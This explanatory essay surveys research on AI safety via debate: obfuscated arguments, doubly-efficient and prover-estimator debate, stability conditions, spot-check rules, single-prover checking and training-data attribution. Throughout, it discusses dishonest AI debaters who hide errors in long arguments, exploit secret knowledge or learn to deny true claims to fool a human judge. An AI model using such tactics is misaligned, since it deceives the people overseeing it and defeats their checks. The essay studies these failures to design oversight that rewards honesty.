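The honest debater could instead start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is suspicious. Barnes and Christiano saw this as the obvious next step, but an expert may have only an intuition, learned from many earlier problems, that the opponent's approach to the question is messy. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics it might seem odd to avoid an argument about energy, which is usually simpler. In quantum physics, Barnes would have had no idea which kinds of argument were reasonable.

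### Why experts can know more than they can show

A physicist can explain in a sentence or two why floating ice does not change the water level when it melts. As in the iceberg debate, the ice displaces its own weight of water. Melting does not change that weight, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface. A layperson who doesn't trust that floating ice displaces its own weight needs a much longer explanation, perhaps one based on the pressure on each part of the ice.

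Suppose the dishonest debater uses a long series of claims about pressure to argue that the water rises. The physicist's principle shows that the conclusion is wrong, but not which claim is false, because the argument doesn't use the physicist's reasoning.

Barnes and Christiano expect this mismatch to be common. Experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson can check at every step and that makes the layperson equally confident. An AI system could be in the same position if it has learned concepts that give it the answer quickly but don't help it find errors in arguments that people can understand. Even if it could find such errors, it might be unable to convince the judge that it could. The judge would then have no reason to treat its failure to find one as a sign that the argument was sound.

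*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how an error that neither debater can locate makes a debate as long as the full explanation it was meant to avoid. Suppose Alice, an AI debater, reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. When the debate can narrow to one step, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, her opponent Bob challenges one, and Alice explains only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if one step is wrong and neither debater knows which, Bob has to go through the explanations of all 1,000, which takes a million steps.

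### Debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE and NEXP theorems assume debaters that could factor RSA-2048 and point to the interval where the claim is false. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real AI systems, though limited, would have clever ways of representing problems whose human-readable arguments were exponentially long, and could unpack only the disputed parts for the judge. They later came to think this was too optimistic.

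A debater limited to polynomial time can examine only polynomially many steps of an argument. If the argument has exponentially many steps and the debater has no shortcut to the error, its search will almost certainly fail. The judge can therefore learn something from the absence of an objection only if the debater could have examined the whole argument. But then the debaters could also write the argument out for a fast checker to read, which reduces the power of debate to MA.

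The letters stand for Merlin, who supplies the proof, and Arthur, who checks it using random numbers and so can sometimes be wrong. If the answer is yes, Arthur accepts at least one proof with probability above 2/3, and if the answer is no, he accepts any proposed proof with probability below 1/3. He can make mistakes rare by repeating the check and taking the majority result.

MA still covers many problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) compare the proof to a plan that an AI system proposes, together with a possibly long argument that the plan will work. They consider such problems arguably the most important for safety.

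More recently, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* examined debate rules that can ask for human judgments but have no access to how people reach them. Under any such rules, the number of questions needed for a fixed chance of finding a false sub-claim grows at least in proportion to ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, where *d* is the depth of the argument and ρ measures how easily errors in the sub-claims overturn the claim above them. In the logical construction, an error in either of two sub-claims is enough to overturn the claim above, so ρ is 2 and the number of questions doubles with each level, as the number of leaves does.

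### Writing out the whole argument

In *All of John Schulman's Comments + Replies*, Schulman proposed that each debater write a detailed argument in advance, in language the judge can understand, and read the opponent's. During the debate, they could quote short passages from each other's arguments. If the honest debater quoted a claim and said it was unsupported, the dishonest debater would have to quote the sentences that support it.

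The honest debater could then search the entire argument for a contradiction or an unsupported claim, while the judge read only the disputed passages. In the factoring debate, the dishonest debater would have to support its claim about every interval, which would take far too much writing, whereas the proof of the primality test would easily be short enough to include.

Barnes replied that this would work, and that it was close to how debate would probably run in practice. But the time it takes grows with the length of the argument, so it only works for arguments that the debaters can write down, which again limits it to MA. It could not establish a true answer whose only human-readable argument is too long to write down.

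Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that an AI system proposing a large change to a piece of software would then have to document how and why every part of the code worked, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. They consider this a significant sacrifice. Their alternative, prover-estimator debate, is meant to keep the short path through the tree while making obfuscated arguments a losing strategy.

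## Which debate rules stop hidden errors from deciding the result?

Schulman wanted each debater to write out a full argument before the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) proved guarantees for very similar rules, which they call doubly-efficient debate because the rules limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater does only slightly more work than solving the problem would take, and the judge does far less. The honest debater can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

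### Human judgment as an oracle

Proofs about debate need a mathematical stand-in for the person judging it. In the original theorem, this was the procedure *H*, a fast program. Nobody can write a program that decides, as a lawyer would, whether a contract clause is fair, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead use an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. The rules of a debate can specify when to consult the oracle, but they can't depend on how it reaches its answers. The oracle can also represent other outside sources, such as a search engine or a camera.

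The black box is a theoretical reason to use two debaters rather than one. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, a single untrusted prover can convince a fast checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But the proof turns the whole computation into algebra, which requires the computation's exact code, so the theorem no longer holds if some steps consult a black box. Two competing debaters can still narrow a dispute to one step, because they don't need to know what happens inside it.

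The debaters also consult the oracle, but they predict a person's answer instead of asking for it, so only the judge's questions take up a person's time.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and plans to search the literature, drop any study with a clear methodological flaw and analyse the rest. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, including her prediction of what a person would say about each study. Bob points to one step that he considers wrong, and the judge checks it with at most one question to the oracle. If the work takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, but the judge's limit of one question stays the same however large *T* is. Obfuscated arguments don't help a dishonest debater under these rules, because Alice has to write out every step and Bob has time to check them all.

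People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so a second version of the rules uses probabilities. Alice might leave out a study and predict that three-quarters of people would see a flaw in it. If Bob contests this, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

Small errors in such predictions can add up to a wrong answer over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes a limit *K* on how sensitive the procedure is. If every probability the oracle gives changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer may change by at most *K*δ. The number of human answers then grows with *K*<sup>2</sup> but not with *T*. Even when these theorems call the number of questions "constant", it can be very large. For *K* = 1, settling one disputed step under the published rules takes about 20 million human answers, because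 the judge has to measure a probability to within about 1/600. Better bounds may well exist.

Like Schulman's proposal, these rules work only if Alice can write out an argument that people could check at every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that if a model has learned shortcuts from its training data, that argument might be about as long as the whole dataset.

The same post describes one attempt to keep the argument short, which works for only some problems. When Alice splits a problem into parts, Bob may challenge her to solve a similar problem he made up and knows the answer to. In the factoring dispute, he could multiply two large primes and ask her to recover them. If she failed, the judge would have reason to doubt that she knew which intervals contained no factors.

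### Estimating instead of pointing

An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument knows that some claim in it is false but not which one. Most debate rules still require the debater to point to a claim. In the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025), the debater instead estimates how likely each claim is to be true.

The two debaters have different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and defends her answer. Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities. A debate runs as follows:

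1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives an opening payment, whose expected size is proportional to the probability Bob gave her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims, using an agreed rule for how their truth determines the truth of the claim.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims.
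4. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities, and the agreed rule shows whether the claim would hold in that case. Alice gains the gap between this result and Bob's earlier probability if the result lies on the side she named. She loses it if the result lies on the other side.
5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim.
6. At a leaf, the judge decides whether the claim is true. Alice gains or loses the gap between the verdict and Bob's probability in the same way.

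Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Step 4 penalizes him for contradicting himself if he calls a claim false and then accepts everything that supports it.

In the earlier example, Alice supports the false claim that a company will go bankrupt this year by saying that its largest customer will leave and that it could not survive the loss. Bob is sure the company will not go bankrupt, so he gives the claim a probability of 0. He thinks exactly one of Alice's two sub-claims is false but has no idea which. He therefore gives a 50% probability to only the first being true and 50% to only the second being true. The company does not go bankrupt in either case, so the consistency check finds no gap.

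Alice now picks the claim about the customer and has to say whether 50% is too low or too high. If she knows no more than Bob, she is as likely to gain half a point as to lose it, so on average she gains nothing by lying. Bob doesn't have to find the error, but he does have to give probabilities for combinations of the two sub-claims, because they are not independent.

If Alice secretly knew that the customer would leave, she could bet that 50% was too low and profit from defending a false claim. A reader raised this problem in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). Irving replied that the theory assumes that both debaters know the same things, as two copies of one model would, and that the guarantee would fail if Alice were a much stronger or very different model.

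### A stable argument and a fragile one

When Alice is honest, Bob can deny a true claim and spread the error across the sub-claims so that none of his probabilities is far wrong. The stability condition limits how well this works. Suppose each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if the answer to that claim is then wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated.

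Suppose Alice is defending Bali as a holiday destination, and the rules set ρ to 2. She makes two true claims, each resting on five true sub-claims that the judge can decide directly. Her first claim is that Bali is hot in July. Its sub-claims are that each of five weather stations there has recorded hot Julys, and the agreed rule is that at least three must be true. Her second claim is that the person can make the trip. Its sub-claims are that the person has a passport, a visa, a seat on a flight, enough money and time off work, and all five must be true.

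The rewards grow by a factor of ρ with each step towards the leaves. In this example, the opening reward is worth at most 1/4 of a point, the consistency check 1/2 and the judge's verdict 1. If Bob is honest, he gives every claim a probability of 1, and Alice gets only the opening reward of 0.25.

Bob can instead give the main claim a probability of 0 and then tell the truth about the sub-claims. The consistency check finds a gap of 1, so Alice gains 0.5.

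Bob can also keep his story consistent. To deny that Bali is hot, he needs at least three stations to be wrong in every combination. His best option is to spread these errors evenly, which gives each station a 40% chance of being right. Alice picks any station and says that 40% is too low. The judge finds that the station did record hot Julys, and Alice gains 0.6. To deny that the person can make the trip, Bob needs only one requirement to fail. He spreads this error evenly too, which gives each requirement an 80% chance of being true, so Alice gains only 0.2.

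| What Bob does | Alice's score if three of five must be true | Alice's score if all five must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Denies the claim, then tells the truth | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Denies the claim and spreads the error | 0.6 | 0.2 |

When Alice argues from the weather stations, Bob does best by telling the truth. When she argues from the travel requirements, he loses 0.25 if he is honest but only 0.2 if he lies, so he would learn in training to deny a true claim. With a hundred requirements, he could assign each a 99% probability, and Alice would gain only 0.01.

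The difference comes from how many leaves must be wrong to overturn the answer. In the weather argument it takes three of the five, so its stability is 5/3, which is within the limit of 2. In the travel argument it takes only one, so its stability is 5, which is over the limit.

In a deeper tree, Bob may lie consistently through several levels before he contradicts himself or the judge contradicts him. Because the payments grow, Alice gains more at that point than she lost in total earlier.

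### What the theorem promises

For a tree of depth *d*, an honest Alice averages at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> points against any Bob if her argument is stable and she can answer every sub-claim in it. If she lies, a suitable Bob can keep her average close to zero. Stability therefore matters more for the method's usefulness than for its safety, because without it an honest Alice may score too few points, but lying still isn't rewarded.

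Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that Alice answers correctly on nearly all questions in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where she commits to a strategy first and Bob plays the best response to it. To approximate this in training, developers would update Bob several times for each update to Alice. They could also check whether training had worked by looking at Alice's average score, which falls below a known threshold if she lies often or has no stable arguments.

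The proof shows that a good strategy exists for Bob, but not how to find it. It builds Bob's probabilities by repeatedly correcting any pattern of error that Alice could exploit, and each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has. Training would have to find such a strategy another way.

The bound on Bob's work also contains the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of sub-claims in a split. For five sub-claims the factor is 32,768, and for twenty it is about 10<sup>18</sup>. Splits therefore have to be small, but some arguments are stable because they rest on many pieces of evidence.

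In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem of the 2025 preprint. The stability condition now uses the probability of each sub-claim by itself instead of probabilities conditional on other sub-claims.

### Spot checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) gives rules that cover the same stable problems without requiring Bob to estimate anything. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how easily errors among them could overturn the claim. If the result exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues there until it reaches a leaf, which the judge decides.

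The quantity Bob calculates is called fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the smallest ρ for which the split is ρ-stable. Suppose Alice says that most of 90 papers support a statistical assumption, and lists 60 that she says do. If there is no majority, at least 15 of the 60 must be wrong, so checking one at random finds a wrong one at least a quarter of the time, and the sensitivity is 4. If she lists only 46 papers, a single wrong one is enough to remove the majority, and a random check might find it only one time in 46.

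With a limit of 2, Alice could still use the five weather stations, since a check would catch a lie at least three times in five. She would lose immediately if she argued from the five travel requirements. When some sub-claims matter more than others, Bob solves a linear program, a type of optimization problem, to work out how often to check each one.

If Alice's original answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of following the error down at each level of the tree. Over *d* levels, he catches her with probability at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>. With a sensitivity ρ of 4 and five levels, that probability is one in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates would catch a wrong answer 99% of the time. If each claim split into 90 others, the full tree would have almost six billion leaves.

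These guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate because they hold for each question, not just on average over many questions. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning each debater does best by following the honest strategy whatever the other does. Bob no longer needs a strategy fitted to Alice's particular way of lying, which should make training easier. He also doesn't need to know which sub-claims are true, only how the argument is structured.

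The protocol is instance-optimal, meaning that for any given argument tree, no other rules of this kind can find errors with fundamentally fewer questions. The proof of the ρ<sup>*d*</sup> lower bound treats an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker who can see the whole tree. If the checker asks *m* questions about the leaves, there is always a set of leaves that would reverse the answer but that the checker has at most an *m*/ρ<sup>*d*</sup> chance of looking at, so the checker would very probably see the same thing whether the answer was right or wrong.

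This means that changing the order of turns, the scoring or the questions put to Alice cannot rescue a fragile argument, such as a deep one in which each claim needs both of its sub-claims. It may still be possible to find a more stable argument for the same conclusion. The result assumes that human judgment is a black box, which Bob can learn about only by asking. Rules that used knowledge of how people judge might do better, although according to the paper it is implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment as the proof of IP = PSPACE would require.

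### Doing without the second debater

One AI system may be enough if stable arguments can survive random checks. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of them truthful, and they give proof methods that use a single prover. These methods work when a computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The number of oracle questions needed for the check then grows roughly as 1/ε. Checking a computation that tolerates errors in 1% of the answers takes on the order of a hundred questions, multiplied by factors that depend on the method, even if the full computation uses millions.

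Without robustness, the checker may have to repeat every call to the oracle, since any one of them could decide the result. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a result that changes with a single human answer means little. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

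Another of their methods doesn't require robustness and needs only one question to the oracle, but the oracle must have a special algebraic structure. A database such as the web can be encoded in this form, which would let someone check a computation that looks things up in the database, as long as they could trust the encoding.

### How much must the judge read?

The ρ<sup>*d*</sup> bound applies to the total number of questions that Bob and the judge ask, of which the judge's share can be tiny. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript combined that a judge must read to decide correctly. For every problem that debate can solve efficiently, this number grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

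One debate protocol applies its own version of cross-examination to the judge's work. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step of the reasoning the judge would use to reach a verdict. Bob then points to a step he disputes, and the judge reads only that pointer and a few more bits.

The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit the judge reads can send them to one of two places next, so a judge who reads *k* bits has fewer than 2<sup>*k*</sup> places they could look. If every bit of the question could affect the answer, the judge must be able to reach every bit, so for a question of a million bits they must read about 20. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would save at most about three bits.

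These figures again assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether limited debaters can keep the judge's work this small, and how many human judgments about values a debate would also need. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge likewise has to answer only one question, but the debaters have to go through the entire argument. In both cases, finding the error is the hard part, and the judge has little to do once a debater has found it.

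### Which questions have stable arguments?

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes, who had described the obfuscation problem in 2020, praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate. But Barnes did not think it should be a "substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts, and found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge in the post that the result doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

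Jacob Pfau, who has worked on debate with Irving, asked why the result shouldn't change people's minds. He suggested that Barnes might always have known a judge could avoid being fooled, though the result would still be news to most others, or that the proof that a good Bob exists might be too weak to matter in practice. Barnes answered that the protocol does not solve the original examples. A judge could always have stayed safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty was doing so without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same.

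Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment and hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to expose obfuscated arguments. The two differed little about what the theorem shows. It removes the reward for obfuscation, which the 2020 rules could not do, but an honest debater with a fragile argument still can't win. The lower bound of October 2026 strengthens Barnes's point by showing that no rules of the same kind can recover fragile arguments efficiently.

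Thomas Kwa, another reader, asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes replied that the condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Irving added that the argument must also be compact and that Alice must know the answers to its sub-claims. Otherwise she could restate almost any problem in an algebraic form with plenty of independent evidence that nobody could evaluate.

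Arguments are most likely to be stable when their conclusions rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science or a legal case. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a few bad studies don't change the overall conclusion. Brown-Cohen and Irving also described a way to make an argument stable by taking majority votes, if its basic claims have enough independent support.

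The independence of evidence is hard to verify. Ten papers that reuse one flawed dataset look like ten independent pieces of evidence, but can all be wrong for the same reason. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent. Asking several people the same question has a similar weakness, because a majority vote does not correct a mistake that most of them share.

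Software and contracts are less promising. One bug can break a program, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) mention companies and governments that lost millions because of a misplaced comma. Chen and colleagues introduce their work with a contract in which every passage has to be correct, but such a contract doesn't meet their robustness condition, because a single bad clause can spoil it. Doubly-efficient debate can handle such a contract if the debaters can examine every clause.

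Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that, if claims turn out to fall into two classes, debaters would have to prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. Many arguments mix both kinds of claim, and a long chain of merely probable steps fits neither class. The honest argument tree about icebergs that Barnes and Christiano began writing in 2020 had this form. Barnes later thought that the debaters in those experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

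Pfau proposed a way to test how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and debate whether it uses a particular other theorem, while the judge can't see the proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics doesn't show which proof the textbook uses. The honest debater has to argue from a sense of which proof would be natural in a textbook, and Pfau found it unclear what could serve as independent evidence for that.

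Barnes also saw hope in debaters' understanding of an argument as a whole. In the primality proof, mathematical concepts let debaters quickly judge whether a proposed step is right, so they could find an error even though the proof depends on every step. A protocol that recognised such cases could accept some long, fragile arguments. But a model may also know things for which it has no argument that people can follow. Barnes cited Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing translated text.

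## Why is knowledge learned from data hard to defend in a debate?

Some of what a model knows is supported only by past success, not by an argument. Barnes gave Filan an example from physics. One debater, Alice, says that conservation of energy is the more reliable way to solve a certain kind of problem, while the other, Bob, says it is better to work out the forces. Neither can explain why. Alice has tried many problems and found that energy worked better, and Bob says the same about forces.

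Conservation of energy gives the speed of a ball at the bottom of a smooth curved ramp in one line, because only the ramp's height matters. A solution using forces has to follow the slope all the way down, though forces are simpler for other problems. Both methods rest on the same laws and give the same answer when applied correctly, so we can't work out by logic which one leads solvers to the right answer more often. We have to learn that from the results of past attempts.

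### Halving the dataset

In principle, the halving procedure can settle the dispute, just as it can check a count of primes. Suppose the training data contain a billion solved problems, and Alice claims that the energy method works on 800 million of them. She divides this total between the two halves of the data, perhaps 410 million and 390 million, and Bob picks the half whose count he disputes. Since 2<sup>30</sup> is slightly more than a billion, 30 halvings lead to a single problem, and the judge checks whether the energy method solves it. Alice and Bob could use a second debate to count the successes of the force method.

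Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, proved that a procedure of this kind can compare two predictive models. In their example, a researcher must choose between two programs that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction requires an expensive experiment. With help from two competing provers, at least one of them honest, the researcher runs only one experiment and, with high probability, picks a program whose error rate exceeds the better program's by at most a small fraction of the latter. Alice and Bob's dispute has the same form, with the energy method and the force method in place of the two programs.

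The researcher has little work to do because the provers do so much. In general, the provers' work grows exponentially with the input's length in bits, so for 30-bit inputs they must go through about a billion cases. Canetti and colleagues show that no general method with this guarantee can avoid this exponential work, even if everyone can read the programs' code, assuming certain standard problems are as hard as computer scientists believe.

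### What a trained model keeps

Alice and Bob would need to know the exact total for every part of the data the debate might reach. Barnes thought it unreasonable to expect this of debaters that had learned efficiently: "They're going to have thrown all that information away."

Suppose both debaters remember only a rough overall success rate. Alice has to invent smaller totals that add up to 800 million, and Bob has to choose halves at random. When they reach a single problem, Alice's invented result will match the real one 68% of the time if the true rate is 80%, so an honest Alice would lose almost a third of these debates. If the true rate is only 60%, her result will still match 56% of the time, so a dishonest Alice would win more than half. As with an obfuscated argument, Bob may know that her total is too high without knowing which half contains the error.

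Storing the totals would take up a lot of a model's memory. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which contains no patterns to learn, and estimated that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A record of whether one method worked on each of a billion problems can take up to a billion bits, which would fill about 280 million parameters. The model would need another such record for every other rule of thumb it had learned. Morris and colleagues also found that models given more data than they can store begin to generalize, and memorize less of the individual examples.

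Models can learn a summary of their data without keeping the totals behind it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained language models on the results of individual coin flips, and the models could then say whether a coin was biased. Another model, trained only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities, worked out that the unnamed city was Paris. No single training example contained either answer. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models learning complicated patterns. A debater with this ability might correctly report that energy usually works better, but the judge would have no evidence beyond the debater's statement.

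### Sampling, rereading or trusting

Alice and Bob could instead test their methods on a random sample. A hundred problems would distinguish a success rate of 80% from one of 60% more than 95% of the time. To measure a rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, they would need about 9,600 problems. Canetti and colleagues note that if the judge can tolerate an error of this size, the provers can look up the sampled cases and the judge needs to check only one result on which they disagree.

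Sampling works for the energy dispute if the difference is large and such problems are common, but it works badly for knowledge about rare cases. If only 1,000 of the billion examples are relevant, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 99% chance of containing none of them. Canetti and colleagues have a way to sample only from the relevant cases, but it uses the halving procedure, so the provers again need to know the totals. Sampling also requires a rule that someone can state and apply to each example. A model that recognises a dialect or a disease from many faint signs may be unable to produce such a rule.

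Barnes has described three options for questions that a model can answer only because it learned from a large dataset. People can go back through the data for each question, which is very slow. They can refuse to trust the answers, which means they can't use much of what the model has learned. Or they can hope the answers are right, which is unsafe.

A single debate may depend on many claims of this kind, which makes the first option even worse. Barnes concluded that debate alone could handle them only by adding a subtree the size of the whole dataset each time one appeared. Imitative generalization aims to avoid this by going through the data once and recording what can be learned from them.

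### A theory of learning from verdicts

Lechner and colleagues think AI's advantage lies mainly in learning. They point out that a quantum computer can probably simulate any physical computer efficiently, so even a very capable AI system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of problems that are intractable for quantum computers. Their theory is about how many mistakes debaters make while they learn from a judge's verdicts.

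In each round of training, one debater, the Proposer, predicts a yes-or-no answer to a question *x*. The Proposer and its opponent, the Responder, then take turns making *n* arguments each, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer. They know that the judge's decision rule *v* belongs to some set *V* of possible rules, but not which rule it is. A mistake is a round in which the Proposer's prediction differs from the true answer.

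The theory connects the verdicts to the truth through a definition. Let *h*(*x*) be the true answer to each question. The judge's rule *v* validates *h* if, for every *x*, *h*(*x*) is the only answer *y* for which

∃*p*<sub>1</sub> ∀*r*<sub>1</sub> … ∃*p<sub>n</sub>* ∀*r<sub>n</sub>* *v*(*x*, *p*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>n</sub>*, *r<sub>n</sub>*) = *y*,

where the *p*'s are the Proposer's arguments and the *r*'s are the Responder's. This means that the Proposer can secure a verdict for the true answer whatever the Responder says, but can't do so for the false one.

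Suppose the debaters face the same question in every round and have 40 possible arguments. Either the true answer is no and the judge always says no, or the true answer is yes and the judge says yes only on hearing one particular argument, which the debaters can't identify in advance. If they cooperate, they can test two arguments per round and try all 40 in 20 rounds. They make ten mistakes if they alternate between predicting yes and no, and no deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer.

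Ten is the debate learning dimension of this set of judges. To define it in general, Lechner and colleagues consider trees *T* of possible training runs. An adversary chooses the questions and verdicts, and the verdicts along each path *q* have to fit at least one judge in *V*. If *H<sub>q</sub>* contains the sets of true answers that are still possible at the end of *q*, and *m*(*h*, *q*) counts the predictions on *q* that disagree with *h*, the dimension is

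DLdim(*V*, *n*) = sup<sub>*T*</sub> min<sub>*q*</sub> max<sub>*h* ∈ *H<sub>q</sub>*</sub> *m*(*h*, *q*).

The adversary picks the worst tree (sup, the least upper bound), the debaters choose the path through it that suits them best, and the adversary then picks the true answers that make their predictions look worst. The main theorem is that the best deterministic strategy for cooperating debaters makes exactly as many mistakes in the worst case as the dimension. If the dimension is infinite, no deterministic strategy keeps the number of mistakes finite.

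Wrong verdicts cause more mistakes here than in ordinary learning. If the judge in the example wrongly says no five times, the debaters may have to try every argument six times. This takes 120 rounds, and predicting yes and no alternately produces 60 mistakes instead of ten. For some sets of judges with dimension *d*, *k* wrong verdicts cause mistakes in proportion to *kd*. A randomized strategy can always keep the average number of mistakes below 16*kd*. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees a correct answer after most rounds, *k* wrong answers add only about *k* mistakes when *k* is large.

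Lechner and colleagues also question how debaters should be rewarded. If the Proposer always gives a true answer with an irrefutable argument, the Responder loses every round whatever it does. Judged by worst-case losses, every Responder strategy is therefore equally good, including never objecting. In one of their examples, a Proposer whose Responder never objects has a one-in-four chance of starting with a wrong answer and repeating it forever. They suggest minimizing regret instead, which for the Responder counts only the lost rounds it could have won. This gives the Responder a reason to object, and the expected number of mistakes in the example falls to at most 1.5.

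In another example, opposed debaters who minimize regret are wrong in half the rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The opposed Proposer fails because it keeps guessing at a question that the judge has already answered. If it remembered the answer, it would make at most one mistake, and its worst-case regret would be the same. The example therefore shows that debaters can minimize regret and still play foolishly, but it does not show that opposed debaters have to.

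The theory describes how debaters could learn what convinces a judge, but it assumes that every true answer has a winning argument. In the energy dispute, there may be no such argument unless the judge can consult the data.

### Searching the training data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for doing this. The tool takes a response from one of the Allen Institute for AI's open language models and finds passages in it that appear word for word in the model's training data. The largest model's training data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). An index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

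In a debate, such a tool could prove that a document exists and contains certain words, as long as the judge trusts the index. If Alice says that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, she can show a page that says so, and the judge can consider whether the page is reliable. The tool requires the developer to give access to the full training data, which is often proprietary. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the model's response or as evidence that the response is true.

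Exact matching also misses sources that differ in small ways. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. Each new name interrupted the match, and in passages longer than about 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than another method at finding the true source.

In the energy dispute, a search might find one textbook that recommends using energy and another that recommends using forces. Neither passage would show how often each method had worked.

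### Tracing an answer to its causes

Training data attribution is used to find which training examples made a model respond as it did. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it as estimating how the model's output would change if developers removed an example or changed its weight. Developers could measure the effect of removing an example directly by retraining the model without it, but they would have to retrain once for every example.

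Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. For a training example *a* and an output *b*, the influence is

*I*(*a*, *b*) = ∇*L*(*b*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*a*).

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text, and ∇*L* describes how the loss changes with each parameter. *H* describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set, and so how far the parameters would move if *a* were missing. A positive score means that without *a* the model would probably predict *b* less well. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. *H* is also so large for a language model that researchers have to approximate it.

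In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to rank 5 million training documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The models had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ranking all the training data for even one question would have taken about as much compute as the original training. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The answer to a mathematical question almost never appeared there. For the mathematical questions, the influential documents often showed how to do the same kind of calculation with other numbers, and each usually had only a small effect.

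Knowing when to use energy to solve a problem is more like the mathematical questions than the factual ones. If Alice learned it a little from each of thousands of worked solutions, she has no small set of documents to show the judge.

Attribution can also pick out the wrong documents. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts. They then tested whether influence functions could find the sentences responsible for facts that only the full model had learned. Influence functions gave relevant sentences higher scores on average, but at most 35% of the top ten results for a fact mentioned both of the things it connected, such as Paris and France. For models trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% did. Many of the other results mentioned only one of the two. Sindlinger and colleagues warn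 that such errors could lead people to blame the wrong data for a model's behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data.

Each side would also have a reason to choose the training data attribution method that favoured its case. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and found low agreement between methods that use different kinds of information, such as gradients and shared words. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, showed that an adversary can change influence scores, although they tested only simple classifiers. A judge would have to choose the attribution method before the debate and trust whoever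 supplied the model.

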